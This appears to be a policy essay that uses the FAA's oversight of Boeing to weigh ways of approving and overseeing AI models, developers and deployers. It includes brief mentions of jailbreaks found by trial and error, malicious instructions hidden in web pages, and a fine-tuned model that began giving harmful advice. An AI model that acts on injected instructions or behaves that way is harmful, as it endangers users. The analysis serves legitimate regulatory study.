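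The trial would be much more informative about common, minor faults. Suppose inspectors found an average of ten on each aircraft, and the number typically varied by about five from one aircraft to the next. The trial would then probably detect a 15% difference between the two sides. Minor faults are worth counting because they can reveal careless work, but an inspector who is good at spotting scratched panels may still miss a problem with a bolt behind one.

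These calculations also depend on somebody eventually finding the serious defects. The door plug on the Alaska jet took about ten weeks to work loose after delivery and looked normal in the meantime.

Using the FAA's inspections as the standard has a further problem. FAA staff were responsible for certifying the Alaska jet, and its bolts were already missing. If FAA and Boeing inspectors overlook the same hidden faults, their findings will be comparable however many aircraft they examine. In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would choose some aircraft at random, without warning, after Boeing's unit had passed them, and inspect them again. The agency could also compare both sets of inspections with faults that airlines report later. It could still do both, since it has promised to keep auditing Boeing's production.

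### Was it right to return the certificates?

The best reason for letting Boeing issue certificates again is that final inspection isn't a very good use of an FAA inspector's time. An inspector can see whether mechanics fit the bolts while they are closing a door plug, but a month later mostly has to trust the paperwork. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a similar explanation, saying that inspectors would focus on finding risks "earlier in the manufacturing process".

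The FAA is also short of inspectors. The Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that shortages made it difficult for the agency to complete all required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). If a Boeing employee can do the final check about as well, the FAA can assign its own inspectors to work where Boeing's incentives are more likely to cause problems.

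This argument depends on what the inspectors do next. If they visit the right parts of the factory, including on evening shifts, the change could well make new aircraft safer. If the FAA sends them elsewhere to fill vacancies, Boeing will have more authority with fewer checks on its factories. The FAA's announcement included no target for the number of inspections earlier in production, so it will be hard to tell which has happened.

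Bedford told Reuters that Boeing was "doing much better" and that he wanted the agency to be more collaborative without softening its requirements. In September 2026, however, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. A fine for past violations doesn't contradict the trial's results, but it is a reason to want more detail about them than a one-word summary.

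The decision looks reasonable. The trial gave some evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no worse than the FAA's at an inspection that neither could do very thoroughly, but almost none about the company's ability to approve designs. Comparing hundreds of aircraft with the same drawings is good practice for inspectors, but it doesn't test anyone's judgement about the drawings. Boeing might go years without making another design decision as important as the one about MCAS, so a few months of good results can't show how its unit would handle the next one.

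### The approval of the MAX-7 and MAX-10

The FAA kept much closer control over the design of the two remaining MAX versions. It approved the MAX-7, the smallest, on 3 August 2026, two weeks after it returned the certificates. The FAA said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on the flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. By contrast, it had delegated the safety documents for MCAS without fully understanding the redesign.

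The FAA also required changes to the aircraft. Boeing updated the flight-control software and the alerting system, and redesigned the engine anti-ice system, which could have overheated the engine inlet and weakened the surrounding structure. These changes are stronger evidence of a serious review than the number of years it took. But "significant work" is a vague phrase, and Boeing's unit may have made many of the other findings.

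The MAX-10, the largest version, followed on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing tested the aircraft for 1,000 hours on the ground and over 2,000 hours in the air, on almost 1,000 flights. Bedford described the FAA's review as thorough. The agency also concluded that a software problem affecting automatic navigation during some missed approaches was not a safety concern.

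Ryan calls the MAX-10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. This is true only of the act as Congress later amended it, because the original version would have required a more modern alerting system. The MAX-10 does have the improved angle-of-attack system, and its approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Any 737 that receives its first airworthiness certificate from October 2027 must have the improvements, and airlines must add them to existing MAXs by October 2029. Some existing MAXs could therefore fly without them until more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

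Closer review contributed to delays, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Boeing's own technical problems. In 2020 Boeing expected to deliver the first MAX-10 in 2023, but it now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Customers have ordered 1,555 MAX-10s, more than 30% of the MAXs that Boeing has yet to deliver. Airlines had to keep flying older aircraft, which burn more fuel, while they waited, and critics can fairly hold that against the FAA. But the anti-ice problem was a hazard, and fixing it before delivery justified some delay.

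The FAA therefore relied more on Boeing for the final check of each aircraft and less for the most dangerous parts of the design. This division is sensible because a design error affects far more aircraft than a missed fault in one jet.

### The audit that began in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General announced an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the Alaska blowout was one of the reasons. The Inspector General's letter also cited the 2024 finding that FAA inspectors had not ensured that suppliers completed first article inspections. The office had last audited the FAA's supervision of suppliers in 2008. The FAA said it would cooperate fully.

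The auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to a German report, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026). This should be one of the most useful parts of the audit, because the FAA justified the return of the certificates by promising to look for problems earlier in production, and a poor risk assessment could send its inspectors to the wrong places.

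Meanwhile, delays in the wing shop at Renton have slowed Boeing's planned increase in MAX production to 47 a month. Focal News reports that Boeing also plans to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its commercial workforce, through layoffs and attrition. The expert panel had already warned that experienced people were leaving Boeing's ODA unit faster than the company could replace them, and that the FAA team overseeing the unit had a similar problem.

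## Whether separate approvals fit AI models, developers and deployers

The FAA could let Boeing certify finished aircraft again while keeping close control of the MAX-10's design, because aviation law treats designs and finished aircraft separately. A government that wanted the same flexibility with AI would first have to decide what to approve: the trained model, the company that develops it, a product that uses it, or the organisation that deploys the product. Each resembles something in aviation, though some only weakly.

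### The model as a design

A trained model is the closest thing in AI to an aircraft design. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for US law based mainly on the FAA's order on type certification, describes in detail what a type certificate for a model would involve. The regulator in the proposal is an imaginary "Federal AI Administration".

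The process would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No existing model had used that many when the proposal appeared. The regulator could also include smaller models with unusual designs.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator needs before the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and discusses it informally with the regulator | A report of the computing power planned |
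| Before training | Describes the model, its data and its intended use; predicts its abilities; plans safety and security | An application that justifies a training authorisation |
| Training | Tests saved versions against the predictions and plans the final tests | An agreed certification basis, a test plan and the finished model |
| Showing and finding compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Enough evidence to permit deployment |
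| After deployment | Retests the model, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Continued compliance, or the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |

Most unusually, a developer would need permission before its product existed. Aviation has a partial precedent, since a manufacturer needs an experimental airworthiness certificate to fly a prototype. But a half-trained model poses risks that a half-built aircraft in a hangar does not, because a spy could steal the model and testing it might be dangerous.

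The developer would have to predict how well the model would perform at several points in training. If a saved version did much better than predicted, for example by matching the best existing models only a third of the way through training, the regulator could demand tighter security or pause the work. Developers would have a reason to predict accurately, because an overestimate would mean paying for unnecessary security and an underestimate could stop the project.

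During training, the regulator would write the certification basis, combining standard requirements with special conditions for novel features. One such condition might require a model that can browse the web by itself to obey the files that list which pages automated visitors should avoid. The regulator's staff would have full access to the finished model and would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, ideally without saying in advance which ones. The certificate would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

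*Certified Safe* rates 12 practical obstacles to this scheme. Secret training of a large model is one of the minor ones, because few data centres could train one. Five are "deep", meaning approval can't succeed without much more work on them. Two of these, writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one, are the core of type certification. A government could therefore copy the FAA's procedure long before it had reliable requirements to put in the certification basis.

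### Factories and finished copies

The FAA or its delegates inspect every new airliner, since a factory can leave the bolts out of one jet and fit them in all the others. Inspecting every copy of an AI model would achieve almost nothing, because a computer copies the model's weights exactly and the developer can confirm this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files.

Factory approval would therefore cover only the security of the weights, control over versions, and the set-up that delivers the model to users. Security matters more than it does for aircraft, because anyone who copies the weights has a working product without needing the factory that stolen Boeing drawings would require. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying data centres at different levels, depending on how capable an attacker they could keep out.

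Version control is harder to check from outside. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University points out that someone who tests a proprietary model online can't easily tell whether the developer changes it afterwards. The tester may not even know which of several models answered a question. A company could get one model certified and deploy another, and regulators have no well-established way to detect the switch.

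How a model is delivered also affects what it can do. Developers add hidden instructions, filters and tools, and decide how much computing power the model may use on each question. A certificate for the weights alone would cover none of these. If an engineer switched off a safety filter during an upgrade and forgot to restore it, the mistake would resemble the failure to reinstall the door-plug bolts, except that it could affect every user at once.

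### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest making the company the main object of regulation. The rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the few companies at the frontier.

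They object that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to a model's abilities. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI soon released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

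Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and legislators would have to specify which of these operations count. They could instead regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities, but developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Rules for particular uses have a different weakness, which is that a business that buys a model can do little to find out whether training has made it deceptive. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw it.

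Their argument is strongest on risks that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is good at carrying out complex plans and a weaker one that knows dangerous biology. Each could pass its own tests even if the two were hazardous together. Only a regulator that looked at the whole company would be likely to notice these risks.

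Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a model counts as new. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and attach software to them. A type-certification system needs a rule for which of these changes require new approval, as aviation does with its changed product rule. Under a firm-level system, the developer could report regularly on new abilities and dangers in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision likely to increase them, whatever it called the product.

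### Objections to firm-level rules

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. Their answer is good for well-known American companies but may work less well for a foreign developer with obscure accounts.

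A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well below the spending threshold. The largest 2021 language model that *Certified Safe* discusses had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A small company that cheaply reproduced last year's most dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

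Their proposal also leaves open what a covered company must do, which could be anything from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations. Regulating the firm does not settle how safe a model has to be, and a regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous release would still have to decide that.

### What deployers must do under the EU AI Act

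The EU AI Act comes closer than US frontier AI laws to regulating the user of an AI system the way aviation law regulates an airline. It distinguishes a "provider", which puts a model or system on the market under its own name, from a "deployer", which uses a system in its work. A system is a product built around one or more models, so its provider may be a different company from the model's developer.

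The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or emergency patients, and are not yet in force. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

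Some lighter duties already apply to deployers. They must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original duty was to ensure it (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Transparency rules have applied to providers and deployers since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a deployer that publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial.

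A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 divides responsibility between providers and deployers unusually clearly. Providers may not sell systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must take reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to create such material, so a deployer that uses the system lawfully isn't responsible for safeguards the provider failed to include.

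When the high-risk rules begin, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must make it possible for these people to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it dangerous. They resemble the flight manual that an aircraft manufacturer supplies to an airline.

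But a deployer can start without a regulator's approval, unlike an airline, which needs the FAA's. The act also does not require the people overseeing a system to pass an official test like those pilots take. That seems reasonable for an office using a CV filter, but less so for a hospital relying on AI for urgent decisions.

Critics think the high-risk rules need more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the rules demand too much and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic. The delay gives providers more time to prepare, but it also means Europe will have little evidence before 2028 about whether these deployer duties work.

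### Registering models and agents

A government could also register models without deciding whether each one was safe. Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in 2023. Developers would tell the government how much data and computing power they had used, where the data came from, which tests they had run and what they knew about the model's risks. The information would be confidential, and developers wouldn't have to pass any test.

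Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. The check might happen automatically each time a customer's software called the model. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

An off-switch for an AI model would act like an order grounding an aircraft type, but it could take effect much faster. Airliners can finish their flights before airlines take them out of service, whereas a hospital might lose an important system mid-shift. A workable off-switch would need exceptions or a warning period for some users, which would also give people with bad intentions more time.

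Hadfield would also register AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent might hire a supplier or sign a contract, and anyone it harmed would need to know whom to sue. Registration would connect each agent to a responsible person or company, as an aircraft's registration identifies its owner. A government could also make some agents legal persons, which would then need assets or insurance to pay claims.

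The register is easier to build than a certification system because it doesn't depend on agreed safety standards. It also gives officials some of the information they would need to write those standards. But it adds little protection until someone with the authority to act on the disclosures examines them.

### What existing laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both with the EU act.

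| Aviation approval | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable; high-risk systems will need an assessment before sale | A public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but no approval | Safety framework covers frontier models, but no approval |
| Factory | Quality system for providers of high-risk systems; security duties for the most capable models | Safety framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Security forms part of the safety framework |
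| Individual aircraft | No certificate for each copy | No certificate for each copy | No certificate for each copy |
| Company | Provider's procedures, mainly as a condition of selling its products | Main focus: safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Main focus: registration, safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Operator | Duties for deployers, but usually no prior approval | Not covered as such | Not covered as such |
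| Pilot | Competent overseers for high-risk systems, but no licence | Not covered | Not covered |

The two state laws combine the methods that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. California's law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its most extensive duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law uses the same revenue figure. A company's model helps determine whether the laws cover it, but most of the duties concern the company's conduct.

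None of the three laws reproduces aviation's full set of approvals. The EU law covers the most objects, but it imposes many duties without requiring companies to get a government certificate first. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025 according to European Parliament Research, but both state laws will be in force well before the EU's high-risk rules.

### Missing standards and failure rates

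Type certification depends on agreed means of compliance, and AI has very few. In May 2023, the European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

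The first standard concerns companies, probably because organisations in many industries have quality systems and auditors know how to inspect them. Nobody has comparable experience of showing that a general-purpose model is safe. Developers have thousands of tests, but models often score close to the maximum on the popular ones within a few years, and a good score may be weak evidence about behaviour that the test didn't cover.

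Failure rates are even harder to establish. The FAA can limit the expected casualties from certain hazards of a commercial rocket launch to 0.0001, because engineers can estimate where debris will fall and how many people are there. *Certified Safe* found no reliable way to produce such figures for most AI risks, though it left open whether a regulator needs them.

If a model refused all 30,000 test requests for help with a serious crime, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as in Boeing's certification trial. If users sent a million such requests a day, up to 100 could succeed.

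Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that users' requests resemble the testers'. A hostile user can keep changing a request until one version works, then publish that version for others to use. An aircraft can carry a second, independent sensor in case the first fails, but a second copy of the model gives no protection against this kind of attack, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

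Aircraft designers also have to consider hostile people, but aviation deals with hijackers largely through separate security measures, such as locked cockpit doors. An AI developer can't separate users from the model in the same way, because their messages are its normal input. A model that reads web pages may also receive malicious instructions from strangers.

### Uses nobody listed, and copies nobody controls

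An airliner's certificate can include operating limitations because people know roughly what an airliner is for. People may use the same AI model to draft a letter, write software or advise a surgeon. A certificate that allowed only listed uses would forbid many useful ones that nobody had thought of, while one that allowed broad categories would require the regulator to approve uses it had never examined.

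Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate both at its source and in the appliances that use it. This is a helpful way to divide AI oversight. A regulator could test a model for dangers that arise in almost any setting, such as help with weapons, and leave medical accuracy to whoever approves a medical product. But a fault in the model may appear only in the medical product, so whoever approves that product needs to know what the first regulator tested.

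Separate approvals are harder to apply to open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run or change them. There is no single operator whose permission a regulator can withdraw, and suspending a registration won't delete downloaded copies. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register before using a downloaded model internally, noting that open models were then too small to count as frontier models. Open models now trail the best closed ones by months, so governments have less time to decide.

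Regulators approving an open model would have to consider what people could do to it later. *Certified Safe* suggests that they test each model using the methods its future users would have, including further training if the developer plans to release the weights. That would be much stricter than testing the model as delivered, but it makes sense because the developer can't recall the model if somebody later removes its safeguards.

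Danger can also arise before a developer releases anything. An airline doesn't carry passengers on an unapproved design, but an AI company can use a new model for its own software development or research within hours. *Certified Safe* classes secret internal use as a deep problem and recommends protecting employees who report it. California requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Approval at public release, the obvious counterpart of a type certificate, would come too late to address these risks.

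### A hospital changes the job

Suppose a developer has a certificate for a general-purpose model it trained with 10²⁶ operations. A software company buys access and fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on 50 million word fragments from clinical notes. It then adds tools that let the model read patients' records and reorder an emergency department's waiting list. A hospital in the EU buys the finished system.

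The table shows which approvals a full aviation-style scheme would reopen, and what the EU act would do once its high-risk rules apply.

| Change | Approval to reopen | EU treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The company fine-tunes the model | Model design, with a broad sample of the original tests | The company does not become a provider of the model |
| It adds tools and sells the system for triage | Product design and delivery set-up | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed |
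| The hospital starts using it | Operator approval, including staff training and emergency procedures | The hospital has deployer duties but needs no operator certificate |
| The developer later retrains the model | Model design, then the product if its behaviour may have changed | Still the same model, though the company must check whether its system has changed substantially |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment. By that rule, this fine-tuning would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations on a model with 500 billion weights. The company would need roughly 220,000 times as much compute to exceed the one-third threshold.

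Even above the threshold, the company's duties would cover only its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This resembles a supplemental type certificate for an altered aircraft. Orrick also notes that further training by the original developer never creates a new model under these guidelines, however much computing power it uses.

The compute limit spares thousands of small businesses from needing approval for minor changes, but it is a weak test of risk. Technology's Legal Edge reports that fine-tuning with fairly small datasets has quickly changed what a model could do. Fine-tuning can also affect a model's behavior in unexpected areas. Hadfield describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it began advising people with marital problems to hire a hitman.

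An aircraft engineer can usually trace which parts a new door affects, but nobody can reliably trace the effects of a change to a neural network. Even a small fine-tune for medical use should therefore mean repeating some tests unrelated to medicine. *Certified Safe* would require that the regulator be told of such changes and, if they were significant, repeat a sample of tests while the model stayed in use.

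The tools create a different problem because adding them doesn't change the model's weights. The model's certificate would remain formally valid, although an error that once produced a bad paragraph could now move a patient down the list. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness when an unchanged sensor could trigger new software. An approval system for AI would have to count a new ability to take actions as a design change to the product, even if the model is identical.

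### Who is responsible when the system fails?

Suppose the system puts a patient with a heart attack near the bottom of the list. The clinical notes used for fine-tuning came from a hospital that records chest pain differently. The tool also cut off the end of the patient's long medical history, and the nurse did not check the ranking because the tool's rankings had been right for months. Any one of these faults might have been harmless on its own.

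The developer could say its certificate never covered triage. The software company could say it warned the hospital to check every ranking, and the hospital could reply that nurses had no time to do so. With separate approvals, each holder may meet its own requirements even though nobody has tested the combined system under realistic conditions.

The EU act deals with part of this problem by making the provider of the high-risk system, here the software company, responsible for the whole product. Under the text published by Osborne Clarke, the company must test the system before sale, give the hospital clear instructions and investigate dangerous failures with the hospital's help. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must make the engines work safely in its aircraft even though another company holds the engines' type certificate.

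Responsibility can also move from the company to the hospital. If the company had sold the system only for searching records, and the hospital decided to use it for triage, the hospital would become the provider. It would need a quality management system and a formal assessment, and it would have to keep technical documents for ten years. The rule is fair because only the hospital knew about the new use. But a department manager could easily make the hospital a provider without realising it, and few hospitals could do the technical work alone.

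The software company also depends on the developer for information. If the developer retrains the model overnight, the company can't judge the effect on triage unless it knows about the change and has time to test it. The most useful protection may be requiring the developer to keep the old version available until companies with high-risk products have tested the new one.

### Layers or a single regime for developers

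The hospital example is the best argument for separate approvals. Firm-level rules for frontier developers would not cover the software company, which spends far less than $1 billion on AI, or the nurses' working conditions. Separate approvals also let a regulator stop the triage system without disabling the same model for everyone else. Each approval can require evidence that its holder has, so the hospital would answer for staff training and staffing, and the developer for the security of the weights.

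The best argument for a single regime is that the leading developers control many of the layers themselves. The same company may train a model, run the data centre, choose the filters, sell the finished product and use it internally. It can change several of these in a week. If every change needed a separate approval, the company would constantly be waiting, or the regulator would start approving changes without much scrutiny. Under a single regime, inspectors who understood the whole company could follow a risk from one product to another.

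Aviation regulates both products and companies, so a manufacturer has a type certificate for its design and a continuing duty to run a safe organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also keep rules for models and uses, but they want those rules to play a smaller part in regulating frontier AI.

Firm-level rules look like the better starting point for the most capable models. They can cover internal use, stolen weights and dangerous combinations of models, and they don't depend on a complete list of safety tests. Prior approval is already more practical for a product such as the triage system, because a regulator can compare the system's rankings with those of experienced nurses and with what later happened to the patients.

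A type certificate for a general-purpose model is the least ready of these approvals, because nobody yet knows what its certification basis should contain. Regulators could learn some of this by supervising developers, whose incident reports, failed tests and records of internal use would show which requirements prevented harm. The FAA learned what to require of aircraft in much the same way, from decades of accidents and near misses.

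## Who should assess frontier AI, and who should be able to block a release

Whichever approvals a government requires for AI, someone must examine the evidence and someone must be able to stop a release. In 2026, two leading AI companies, two members of Congress and an advocacy group published competing plans for dividing these jobs in the United States. Meanwhile, the federal government had begun intervening in releases without publishing its procedure.

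### Current US practice

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes another part of the order, a planned clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that companies could choose to join. The White House put the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, in charge of evaluating the risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

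On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice.

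In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard. An airline that loses its certificate can at least appeal to the NTSB.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main civilian tester of frontier AI. Developers voluntarily let it test some models before release. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate.

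CAISI's long-term funding is also unsettled. A draft bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, but the narrower bill that followed left out that funding. The House science committee advanced a separate bill on 25 June that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if that bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

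### Anthropic's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged from those tests that the risk was unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

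Amodei's proposal differs from aviation certification in two ways. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many findings, whereas Amodei wants outsiders to do the testing. An airliner also may not carry passengers until its manufacturer has convinced the FAA that the design is safe, whereas under a power to block dangerous models, the government might have to prove that a model is dangerous while the developer goes ahead with the release.

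Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

The evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and have access to its most capable models. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The company could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

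Anthropic offers several options for blocking a model and doesn't choose between them. In one, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on models already in use. It could do so if the company had skipped a required report, if the evaluator lacked independence, competence, time or access, or if a required assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The government might have to sue, and temporary orders would be available if the danger was imminent.

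An optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if government scientists found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed, the agency might be unable to act on it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts warned that more crashes were likely.

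Anthropic has an interest in these rules. They would cover its main competitors as well as itself, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. It has had two models withdrawn, so it would also benefit from limits on arbitrary decisions.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would make CAISI responsible for testing. Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

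If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A budget cut could therefore weaken the requirement without a vote to change it.

The deadline would also need careful drafting, because a developer could use up most of the time available for checking its test results by handing them over late. Counting the time only from when CAISI had everything it needed would remove the incentive to delay.

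OpenAI would add to these tests annual audits by outside firms and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection for those that follow the rules.

A tester without a veto suits OpenAI because the company would keep the final decision on its own releases. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. But the plan would still create risks for the company, since a published warning from CAISI could embarrass it and might later help people who sued it.

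### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would rely on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it in July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

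Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would have further duties, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
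| More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its safety practices are adequate |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. A licensed independent verification organization would carry out the ongoing assessment, which is much harder than auditing compliance. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the certification process could have passed the 737 MAX.

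The developer would choose its verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable report, it would have to file an update within a week.

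The simultaneous reports address one of the worst problems in the MAX case, which was that some unit members' concerns never reached the FAA. Under the bill, a developer could not hold back a verifier's report while disputing it with the verifier.

### A standard that weighs benefits

The verifier would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

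Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model could pass a cost-benefit test. The FAA's limit on catastrophic failures stays the same however useful the aircraft would be.

Verifiers can reasonably give some weight to benefits, since a model might help prevent disasters as well as cause them. But they would have to estimate the benefits of a product that nobody had used yet, and much of their information would come from the company selling it. The people exposed to a disaster might also receive few of the benefits. Commerce would have to write minimum requirements for these assessments, and it could reduce the problem by setting a maximum risk that no benefit could justify exceeding.

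### Licences, emergency orders and gaps in the bill

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it might also encourage them to list every trivial fault to protect themselves. The FAA's audits of ODA holders already produced too many minor findings.

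A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

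The bill would also make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the June action against Anthropic on those grounds would have to explain themselves in writing. They might still be able to use export controls for another reason.

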